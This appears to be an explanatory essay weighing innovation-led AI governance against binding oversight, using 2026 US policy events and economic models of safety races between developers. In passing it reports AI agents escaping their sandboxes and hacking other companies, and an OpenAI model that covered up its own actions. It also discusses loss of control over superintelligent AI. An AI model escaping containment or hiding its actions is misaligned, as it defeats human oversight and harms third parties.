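# Can market incentives and voluntary practice keep AI safe without binding regulation?

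## What the dispute is about

Broadly, governments can either leave the work of keeping artificial intelligence safe to the companies that build it, or write duties into law and give a public body the power to check compliance. The United States is weighing both. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The bills before Congress, by contrast, range from compulsory audits to a ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI capable enough to escape human control.

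The *innovation-led approach* relies mainly on better technology, competition, voluntary practice and existing law to keep AI safe, without new binding rules for AI developers. *Binding oversight* means legal duties on those developers, enforced by a public body that can check compliance and impose penalties. Most of the argument concerns *frontier developers*, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

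*Doomsday framing* presents AI policy chiefly as a matter of preventing human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. *Catastrophic risk* is a broader notion: the risk of very large harm from one event or cause, which some laws define by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. People often confuse the two. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* recounts that when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, a colleague put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. An argument for legislation that rests on that estimate is doomsday framing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A legislator could vote for that bill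 while thinking that talk of extinction is nonsense.

"Catastrophic regulation" can mean rules aimed at catastrophic risk, or rules that would themselves be a catastrophe for innovation. Reading a bill is enough to tell whether it fits the first meaning, but the second depends on evidence about its effects. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, arguably fits both. It would forbid superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, and Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls such regulation "industry-killing". The FRONTIER Act is certainly aimed at catastrophic risk, but it is less clear that it would do serious damage to innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that it covers only developers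 that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

### The innovation-led case

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long defended what he calls permissionless innovation, set out the general form of the view in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). He argues that a new technology should be treated as innocent until proven guilty, that people should be free to experiment, and that harm should be repaired afterwards through the courts. For frontier AI, the case needs five premises, and its advocates rely on some more than others.

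One argument for relying on market incentives is that unsafe products hurt the firms that sell them. A developer whose model causes a disaster damages its reputation and invites action from regulators. Winter and Bullock criticize a market-only policy, but they grant in *Radical Optionality* that this incentive is strong. Hyden concludes that companies "can and should feel free to self-regulate", and he points to Anthropic's disclosure that foreign adversaries had tried to use its technology to build weapons. The disclosure is decent evidence that a firm will watch for bad customers, but weaker evidence of what it will do when the danger lies in its own best product.

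Another argument relies on existing law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, holds that statutes on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection are "sufficient to handle much of the possible downside". Thierer adds injury suits, class actions, contract law and agencies' power to recall products. On this view, existing law and the testing that companies already do cover the main risks. The qualifier "much" matters, though, because these remedies are poorly suited to a mass-casualty event. They are better suited to cases like a biased lending model, where an identifiable victim can sue an identifiable firm over a loss that money can make good.

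Research is supposed to solve the problems that existing law does not cover. Thierer argues that designers find out how a system fails by running it, and learn from each failure what to change. A rule that forbids trials until someone has proved the system safe therefore also prevents these discoveries. He adds that rules written in advance miss harms nobody foresaw, so precaution can fail even at preventing harm. This is a serious argument about how people learn to make systems safe, and it applies to regulators as much as to engineers.

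The fourth premise is that early rules are costly and often wrong. Cato thinks it "perhaps the height of policymaker hubris" to design a comprehensive framework while the technology is changing this fast. Mistakes also tend to persist. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated. Regulation may also protect large companies from competition, because they can absorb compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up. They therefore lobby for rules, a process known as regulatory capture. Cato applies this argument to rules that depend on model size or computing power, which is odd, because a rule that starts at 10^26 operations exempts nearly every start-up. Cato also argues that AI will advance elsewhere whatever Washington does, so American rules would give China the lead. That argument works only if the rules substantially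 slow American developers and foreign developers continue unhindered.

Finally, advocates say that talk of doomsday distorts policy. Matthew Petti argues in the magazine Reason that fear of superintelligence leads would-be regulators, including industry leaders, to favour keeping AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". The public, he says, would then lose its understanding of the technology and the tools to defend itself against misuse. Petti could be right even if the fear is well founded, since a real danger can still lead to bad policy. Cato argues from history that new technologies nearly always arrive with doomsday scenarios and that their benefits have always dwarfed the harms. That record gives some reason for calm, but it is little guide to an unprecedented harm, and Cato itself allows that the arguments against AI are "not without plausibility".

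New rules are unnecessary if the claims about incentives, existing law and research are true, and harmful if the claims about early rules and doomsday framing are true. A reader can easily accept that legislators write bad rules and still doubt that a company's reputation protects people who never bought anything from it.

The Trump administration holds a political version of the view. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In February the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill in Utah that would have made large developers publish safety plans,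 according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its conduct has not been fully consistent with this view, however. In March it proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and it is considering whether to give the September accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### The case for binding oversight

The opposing case rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, so the firm does not count them. Winter and Bullock class the gravest AI risks, which are threats to national security, democratic stability and social order, as externalities. Most of the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers and so cannot punish it by switching supplier. In a small example from the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped the "sandboxes" meant to contain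 them and hacked into other companies, according to Sanger (2026).

The innovation-led approach relies on competition to reward safety, but competition may instead erode restraint. If each firm expects its rivals to cut corners, each has a reason to do the same, which leads to a race to the bottom. People inside the companies recognise this pressure. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, when the company stopped work on a new model that had covered up its own actions. OpenAI chose caution that time, which supports the innovation-led side. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where required, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety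 Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. The companies would not need such an agreement if one of them could slow down alone without losing ground to the others.

The firms are also responsible for checking their own compliance. Trump meant it as praise when he said of the signatories, "They're really going to be policing each other." Sanger replies that drug companies do not approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped to write a very similar set of pledges for President Biden in 2023, told him that its drafters had known that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", and that the federal government must now act again. Buchanan has an interest in the matter, having consulted for Anthropic and other firms, but here he is describing the limits of pledges he helped to write. The 2026 accord goes further than the 2023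 pledges because the companies promise to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, but no public body can penalise a firm that breaks this promise.

Someone has to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release, and there is no agreed threshold. A compute threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act, measures the computation used in training, which is only a proxy for danger. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as help make a biological weapon. A risk threshold would state what probability and size of harm is unacceptable. Supporters of binding oversight conclude that, while the threshold remains vague, a company under commercial pressure should not set it. The vagueness is also a problem for their position, because a regulator cannot enforce a threshold that nobody can state. Winter and Bullock make this complaint about precautionary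 rules, which they say offer little guidance on what to regulate.

The hardest premise for the innovation-led side to answer is that some harms cannot be undone. Learning from failure works when a society can absorb the failure. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible, and their colleagues warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI systems and called for national and international institutions that could enforce standards.

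Thierer would accept the most extreme precautionary controls only for harms that are, among other things, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. In 2022 he put autonomous weapons in that class and "the vast majority" of AI technologies outside it. But a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations would leave that majority alone and cover only a handful of developers at the top. A good part of the dispute is therefore about whether the most capable models now belong in the class for which even Thierer would accept such controls.

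### Positions in between

Some proposals would legally require AI firms to undergo safety checks by private auditors. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a seat in Congress, wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for firms that violate them. This approach combines legal penalties with the expertise of the private sector, where most of it is. How well it works depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

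Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, prefers rewarding AI safety to mandating it. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, tax relief for customers who buy certified systems, priority in federal procurement, and public honours for breakthroughs. He models the scheme on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave already wealthy drug companies a reason to spend more on rare diseases. Arbel admits that it is hard to distinguish safety research from ordinary work on capabilities, since scores on many safety tests rise simply as models become more capable. He would rely on attestation and audits to tell the two apart.

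Arbel's case for incentives was partly political. In April 2026 he saw little appetite in Washington for mandates, so incentives were what reformers could get. That assessment dated quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Trump can still veto legislation. The case for rewards now has to rest on their merits, chiefly that they could produce the safety techniques a later mandate would require.

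Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI before they actually do so. They propose reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and staff who can test a model before its release. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost and the burden on companies to be "negligible". The White House evidently disagrees about the burden. The Utah bill that it called unfixable consisted largely of measures from this list: a published safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and a right for whistleblowers to sue. Winter and Bullock offer their policy as common ground for optimists and pessimists, but an administration hostile to state rules may still see it as the kind of regulation it is trying to stop.

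### From promise to licence

The choice is wider than "regulate or don't". In rough order of how tightly they bind, the instruments are these:

- A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. Signatories of the September accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
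- Under requested access, the government asks to see a model before the public does. A June 2026 executive order asks for a month, where an earlier draft had 90 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.
- Rewards, such as Arbel's tax credits, pay firms that meet a safety standard and leave the others alone.
- Disclosure duties make developers publish their safety plans and report incidents, but do not dictate what the plans contain.
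- Audit duties bring in an outside organisation to check a developer's claims, as the FRONTIER Act would require.
- Liability lets victims sue. Two bills would create claims against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.
- Emergency powers let an official halt a model already under development or in use.
- A licence reverses the default: the developer may not release the model, or perhaps even train it, until a public body approves.
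- A ban forbids a class of system outright, as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

The order is only rough, because an open-ended liability rule could cost a developer far more than an easily obtained licence, and one statute can combine several instruments, as the FRONTIER Act does with incident reports, audits and emergency orders. A federal law can also override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. A weak federal statute that displaced strong state ones would reduce binding oversight while appearing to add to it, which is why much of the fight in Congress is over whether stricter state laws would survive.

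### Where the frontier developers stand

The companies do not back the innovation-led approach, or no longer do. In 2023 many of them made voluntary pledges to Biden. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed Trump's order on early access (Fortune, 2026). By mid-July Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

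OpenAI then moved well along the range. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company asked for rules that include evaluations a model must pass before deployment, which is not far short of a licence. Within days Altman was saying that companies should start on safety measures without waiting for legislation, and by the end of the month OpenAI had signed the voluntary accord. Acting before a law arrives is consistent with wanting one, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, did not sound particular about which law, saying "Whatever we can get through" in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

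Those who agree that rules are needed also disagree about what the rules are for. Altman described a basic difference in outlook between OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with Politico, which the Hungarian news site 444 summarises in *„A világnak el kell fogadnia”* (2026). He argued that the world has to accept some bad things, including fraud and hacking, because people will do vastly more good than harm with the technology. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

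Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that AI companies seeking permission to coordinate on safety want barriers to entry: "That sure sounds like moat digging." His suspicion matches Cato's warning about capture, and the companies clearly have a commercial interest in it. But a company could ask Congress for mandatory evaluations either to keep out competitors or because its own models had frightened it, so the request alone doesn't show the motive.

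## What economic theory predicts when competing firms set their own safety level

### The case for learning by deploying

Most of the theory behind the innovation-led approach builds on the point that nobody knows in advance every way a new technology will fail, so somebody has to use it to find out. Thierer, in his essay for the Technology Liberation Front, borrows Virginia Postrel's description of mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". The argument weakens quickly once mistakes are hard to correct.

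Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, base their economic argument on how little regulators know. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and never mentioned large language models. Rules written with so little knowledge can also block safety improvements. In 2024 Bryan and Teodoridis saw growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align, or make do what users intend. If so, a cap on model size could prevent the discovery that makes models safe. They also use an example from the economist Joshua Gans, in which one kind of model has shown clear benefits and clear harms, while an alternative design is untried. Punishing the developer of the first may push it towards the second, which could be just as dangerous and less useful. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that theory favours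 liability after the fact, and that only "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms" justify restrictions in advance.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the related argument that AI methods can be invented quickly but products are built and adopted slowly. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the company Epic, that did well in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of road trials only as far as safety allowed.

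Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this slowness that society will have time to adapt. For catastrophic risks, they recommend strengthening society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it (resilience) rather than imposing drastic controls on AI itself. They think such controls would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They do support some regulation. Some of the slowness they count on comes from regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, and they write that when new high-stakes uses appear, "we can and must regulate them". Their optimism also depends on the claim that the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less while companies develop it. Slow adoption doesn't protect people from a system that does damage before its release, so the agents that escaped their sandboxes in the summer of 2026 are a difficult case for their argument.

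Learning by deploying works when people can see the harm, survive it, and stop or undo it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) summarises two formal treatments of these conditions. Gans found that whether it is wise to delay adoption until people understand the harms depends on how they learn about them and whether the harms are reversible. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Bryan and Teodoridis report that Acemoglu and Lensman also found that, if harms are irreversible and correlated and the government cannot tailor taxes to each industry, a planner may want to keep AI out of the riskiest places, such as nuclear plants, until safer industries have shown that the danger is small. Society would still learn by deploying, but the planner, rather than the developer, would choose which industries adopt AI first.

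### When one firm's choice matches society's

Even with a reversible harm, a firm may run risks that society would refuse, because most of the damage is an externality. It is tempting to conclude that an unregulated firm must always be too reckless. Choi and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, since a firm also ignores a benefit, namely the value that consumers get from the product beyond what they pay for it. The two omissions pull in opposite directions. They cancel out exactly when

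(harm to others ÷ the firm's liability) = (consumer benefit ÷ the firm's profit).

"Liability" here is whatever the firm itself would lose in a disaster.

Suppose an AI product earns its maker 10 if it is safe and does total harm of 100 if it isn't, of which the firm would have to pay 20. Consumers gain 40 from a safe product. The firm deploys if its expected profit exceeds its expected liability, which is true when the chance of harm is below 10/(10 + 20), or one third. For society, the full benefit is 50 and the full harm is 100, so deployment is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below 50/(50 + 100), which is also one third. The firm makes the right decision, but only because it ignores the same share of the harm (80 of 100) as of the benefit (40 of 50).

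If consumers gain only 20, the firm still accepts a one-third chance of harm, but society's limit falls to 30/(30 + 100), or about 0.23. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the firm expects to gain 1 from deploying, while society as a whole expects to lose 9.

Making the firm pay for all the harm would overcorrect. With liability of 100, the firm would deploy only if the chance of harm were below about 9 percent, and would hold back many worthwhile products. Liability of about 33 would restore the match. This is a good argument for the innovation-led side. Bryan and Teodoridis also argue that an inventor never captures the whole value of a breakthrough, so liability that is too strong leaves society with too little innovation.

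The result changes when the harm is catastrophic. If consumer benefit is again 40 but the total harm rises from 100 to 10,000, society's limit drops to half of one percent. The firm's limit stays at one third unless its liability rises too, and matching society's limit would take a liability of 2,000, or 200 times the profit. The formula doesn't address the practical matter of whether any court could collect that much or any insurer cover it. Ordinary product risks can satisfy the condition fairly easily, but a very large harm satisfies it only if the firm has an enormous amount to lose.

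Liability can also fail when nobody can prove who caused the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for governments, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In the worked example, if no court could trace the harm to the firm, the firm would face no liability and would deploy the product however dangerous it was.

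The same model gives a precise value to learning by deploying. Suppose the product can stay on the market for two equally important periods, but the firm can withdraw it after the first if it proves unsafe. With the original numbers, the firm's limit rises from one third to one half, because an unsafe product causes losses for only one period while a safe one earns profits in both. Society's limit rises by the same amount. If nobody can withdraw the product, as with a model whose copies are already everywhere, learning that it is unsafe has no value and both limits fall back to one third. In these terms, Thierer's argument concerns the increase from one third to one half, which disappears when the harm is irreversible.

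A firm can also learn by testing a product before release. If the test catches fewer than half of unsafe products, waiting for its result is never worth the delay. If it catches nine in ten, the firm launches immediately only when the chance of harm is below about 0.36, and tests first when it is between 0.36 and 0.83. So the case for experimenting on the public weakens as private tests improve.

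### How a rival changes the decision

A firm with no competitors has reason to use a good test, but competition can remove that reason. Choi and colleagues show how in a game between two identical firms, each of which chooses whether to deploy at once or to test first and deploy in the second period. A firm that deploys first with a safe product keeps the larger share of the market afterwards.

Suppose the profit is again 10 and the liability 20, and the chance of harm is 40 percent. A firm that deploys immediately then loses 2 on average in the first period. Suppose also that the test is perfect, and that the two products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. If both firms wait, they learn whether the products are safe. There is a 60 percent chance that they are, in which case the firms split a profit of 10, so each expects 3. The table shows one firm's expected profit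 over both periods in each case.

| Market share the first mover keeps | Both wait | This firm deploys alone | Its rival deploys alone | Both deploy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2 | Both wait |
| 70% | 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2 | Both wait or both deploy |
| 90% | 3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2 | Both deploy |

When the first mover keeps 90 percent, each firm does better by deploying at once, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.4 instead of 3 if the rival tests first, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival also deploys at once. Both firms therefore deploy, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by testing. Everyone else gets the product a little earlier if it is safe, but faces a 40 percent chance of a harm that the test would have caught. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and it can happen even if neither firm is reckless or acts in bad faith.

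In the 70 percent case, a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait, but will deploy if it expects its rival to deploy, for fear of missing out. Both outcomes are stable, and the firms prefer the one where both wait. A believable voluntary commitment could be enough to keep them waiting, since neither gains by breaking it. Such a commitment is much less likely to work in the 90 percent case, where each firm would profit by breaking it.

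The race is worse when the products are similar. If their risks were independent, the first mover would meet a safe rival only 36 percent of the time, down from 60 percent. A head start would then be worth less, and even a 90 percent share would lead to the outcome in which both firms might wait. Choi and colleagues think frontier AI is closer to the similar case because developers use the same few methods.

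When tests are weaker, Choi and colleagues' model can produce the opposite problem, too little early deployment. If the firms' technologies are alike and their own tests are poor, a firm learns most about safety by watching a rival launch, which it can do at no cost. Each firm then prefers the other to go first, and sometimes neither launches, even though they would jointly profit from finding out whether the technology is safe. As the chance of harm rises, the outcome moves from too much early deployment to too little, and eventually firms stay out whether they compete or cooperate. If liability equals profit and both periods count equally, firms reach that last stage when the chance of harm is about 73 percent. The model therefore does not support the claim that competing firms always move too fast, and a rule that delayed every launch would make the waiting problem worse.

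The actual size of the head start therefore matters a great deal. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large one: users generate data that improves the product, a better model is useful for building its successor, and customers find it hard to switch. They also cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the data advantage can be weak where learning soon levels off. Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability by the formula, then reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity of the technologies. They think direct regulation based on risk, as in the EU's AI Act, may be justified to prevent premature deployment, since governments have few tools for reducing either.

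### Racing to build the technology

The danger in that game begins at launch, but another family of models deals with danger that arises from building the most powerful system in the first place. These models descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its set-up. Several firms each choose a level of safety, which they can't change later. More safety means slower development, so a firm can improve its chance of winning by choosing less of it. If the winner's system causes a disaster, every firm gets nothing.

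The shared disaster might seem to give everyone enough reason to be careful. It doesn't, because a firm also dislikes losing to a rival. For *n* equally placed firms, the expected payoff is

(1/*n*) × safety + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (1 − *e*) × safety,

where "safety" is the probability of avoiding disaster and *e* measures how much worse it is to see a rival win than to win oneself. If *e* is zero, the payoff is simply the probability of safety, and no firm gains by cutting corners to get ahead. If *e* is one, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and a firm will give up a lot of safety to improve its odds of winning. The race to the bottom in this model therefore comes from how badly firms want to beat each other, and any arrangement that shares the winnings would soften it.

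*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competing firms affects safety. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people over a wide range of mental tasks, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed, and the more dangerous the system is when it arrives. This result assumes that the industry's total resources stay fixed as the number of firms grows, so it doesn't cover a new entrant that brings its own money and spends it on safety. In the model, a cautious, publicly funded project could improve outcomes under some conditions.

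They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they can expect a net loss from reaching AGI. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers makes this less strange. Two firms race for a prize worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster would cost each of them 300, whoever causes it. If both race, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. Each firm then expects to gain 30 from the prize (a 60 percent chance of no disaster times a 50 percent chance of winning times 100) and to lose 120 from a disaster (40 percent of 300), for a net of −90. Both would be better off if nobody built the system. But a firm that drops out alone still faces the danger from its rival. If its exit cuts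 the chance of disaster to 35 percent, it expects −105, which is worse than racing. It would leave only if its exit brought the risk below 30 percent.

Competitive pressure helps explain how a chief executive can warn of catastrophe and raise billions for development in the same month without being a hypocrite. It also gives companies a reason to request regulation, since a common rule, as Bueno de Mesquita points out, reduces the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety to keep up with the others. This motive is different from both public spirit and what Ferguson calls "moat digging".

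The model complicates both camps' arguments. The innovation-led approach relies on competition to discipline firms, but in the model extra competitors make the race riskier. Supporters of binding oversight often propose limiting access to computing power, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find can backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make the system safer when it arrives, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. In that case, a cap on resources would make the system less safe. Once the number of firms passes the critical point, the effect on safety reverses. This finding does not count against a compute threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which triggers duties without limiting how much computation a developer uses.

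Dziuda prefers fewer competitors with more support for each. That may be right within the model, but Petti and Cato fear this very outcome, and the model omits the political or economic harm of leaving so much power with two or three companies.

### Whether one firm's restraint spreads

A firm's voluntary promise to go slowly is worth more if its rivals slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they should, provided the promise is credible. When a firm convincingly binds itself to more safety, the race becomes less intense for every firm, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals don't have this reason to slow down if the firm could quietly drop its promise.

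*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how far one developer's restraint spreads to others. It models three developers in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers get through this period in 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and risk falls by less than it would under the common rule.

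Gan attributes the extra risk from racing to two causes. One is an externality, since each developer bears only its share of the danger its speed creates. The other is the contest for commercial leadership, which accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk in his main case. Gan then applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each developer that signed it gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still raise safety effort, but in the model a common limit on speed reduces risk far more. Requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent. A common speed limit would lower it to about 4 percent.

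Gan doesn't treat those figures as forecasts, and nobody else should either. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and when he starts from 25 percent the contest's share drops to 44 percent. A more serious problem is that Gan assumes racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The contest's share is large partly because it includes everything the other causes don't explain. The direction of the result, that one developer's restraint achieves less than a rule for all, is more believable than its size.

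In Gan's model, if every developer also published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real open-source releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals read them too.

Economic theory offers one fairly strong argument for voluntary restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would hold back without government involvement. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger arises when either firm's capabilities run ahead of it. The firms watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is unstable, but the firms can sustain pacing, in which the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger,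 either pattern can persist. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

So self-interest can be enough when the danger to the firms' own profits is great. But firms that weigh only profits would ignore a disaster that killed many people and left both companies in business. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about social losses. Because of this externality, the level of risk at which two companies stop for their own sake could be far above what the public would tolerate.

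Pacing also depends on each firm knowing what the other is doing. If a company can keep new capabilities secret until it deploys them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats a decision to stop as irreversible. When danger is high relative to the gains from further development, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, or if each doubts that the other is rational, they can race until disaster is certain, even though both would rather have stopped. The paper opens at Davos in January 2026, where Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

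Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the danger can increase as firms learn more about each other's capabilities. The results differ because their firms choose a safety level once and can't respond to what rivals do next, so information mainly shows a firm how much safety it must sacrifice to win. Fudenberg and Koh let firms react, so each can use information to reward the other's restraint. That assumption is more realistic for companies that release models every few months. A law that only required developers to disclose their internal capabilities might therefore slow a race without limiting anything directly. However, *Racing to Ruin* also finds that at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

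### Quantities that theory cannot supply

All of the race models above assume that a disaster hurts cautious and careless firms alike. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a setback hurts only the firm that skipped safety work to move faster and save money. The market then punishes carelessness, which makes the innovation-led case much stronger. Each assumption fits some AI risks, depending on how widely the harm spreads. A chatbot that insults customers hurts its maker, and competitors pick up the business. But an attack with an engineered pathogen could also harm companies whose own models had refused to help.

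Within any one model, the prediction depends on numbers that nobody has measured for frontier AI, such as the first mover's market share, the chance of catastrophe, and how much a catastrophe would cost the firm itself. A promise could fix the situation when the first mover's share was 70 percent, but probably couldn't when it was 90 percent. Several of the models also have two stable outcomes for the same numbers, a race and a truce, and can't predict which will occur.

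Real companies also vary more than the models suggest, and the people who run them may care about more than profit. Bryan and Teodoridis describe work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on how competition affects firms with moral aims. Competition makes it harder for such a firm to sell a product that is safer but slightly worse in other ways. It also shrinks profits, so the firm gives up less money by acting morally. The net effect could be positive or negative.

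Several of the models treat competitors as equals, but at least one recent experiment suggests that their relative positions matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human participants into a stylised race and found that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm in second place always races until it catches up. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a real company. But if the finding carries over, the developer most likely to cut corners is the one that has just fallen behind, so a cautious leader offers only modest reassurance.

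## Whether customers, investors, insurers and courts pay for safety

The economic models rest on an assumption about how much a careless developer would lose in a disaster. In practice, customers can leave, investors can sell, insurers can raise premiums and courts can award damages. All of them will pay for safety when their own money is at risk, which covers a good deal of ordinary product failure but much less of the harm to outsiders.

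### Customers

Business buyers care whether AI works. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to adoption by companies. They report that vendors have offered to cover customers' losses without limit to keep sales up. The reinsurer Munich Re sells aiSure, a guarantee that pays out when a model underperforms and causes a loss. Its South African partner claims that this helps small vendors win over banks, according to Gadget's *aiSure insures against AI errors*. The partner is selling the product, but the claim is plausible because a bank loses its own money when its fraud detector approves fraudulent payments.

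Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × standard deviation of returns).

Suppose two AI tools each earn a company $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $400,000 for one and $100,000 for the other. A risk-averse buyer who subtracts half the standard deviation from the average values the first at $800,000 and the second at $950,000, so it will pay up to $150,000 more for the steadier tool. Suppose the developer of the steadier tool also halves the chance that a stranger will use the model to design a pathogen. This barely changes the buyer's return or its standard deviation, so the buyer won't pay extra for it.

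Sales in 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent above the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found this growth disappointing. He blamed models that users disliked, data-retention problems with one of them, and an impressive new model from OpenAI, all of which directly affect paying customers.

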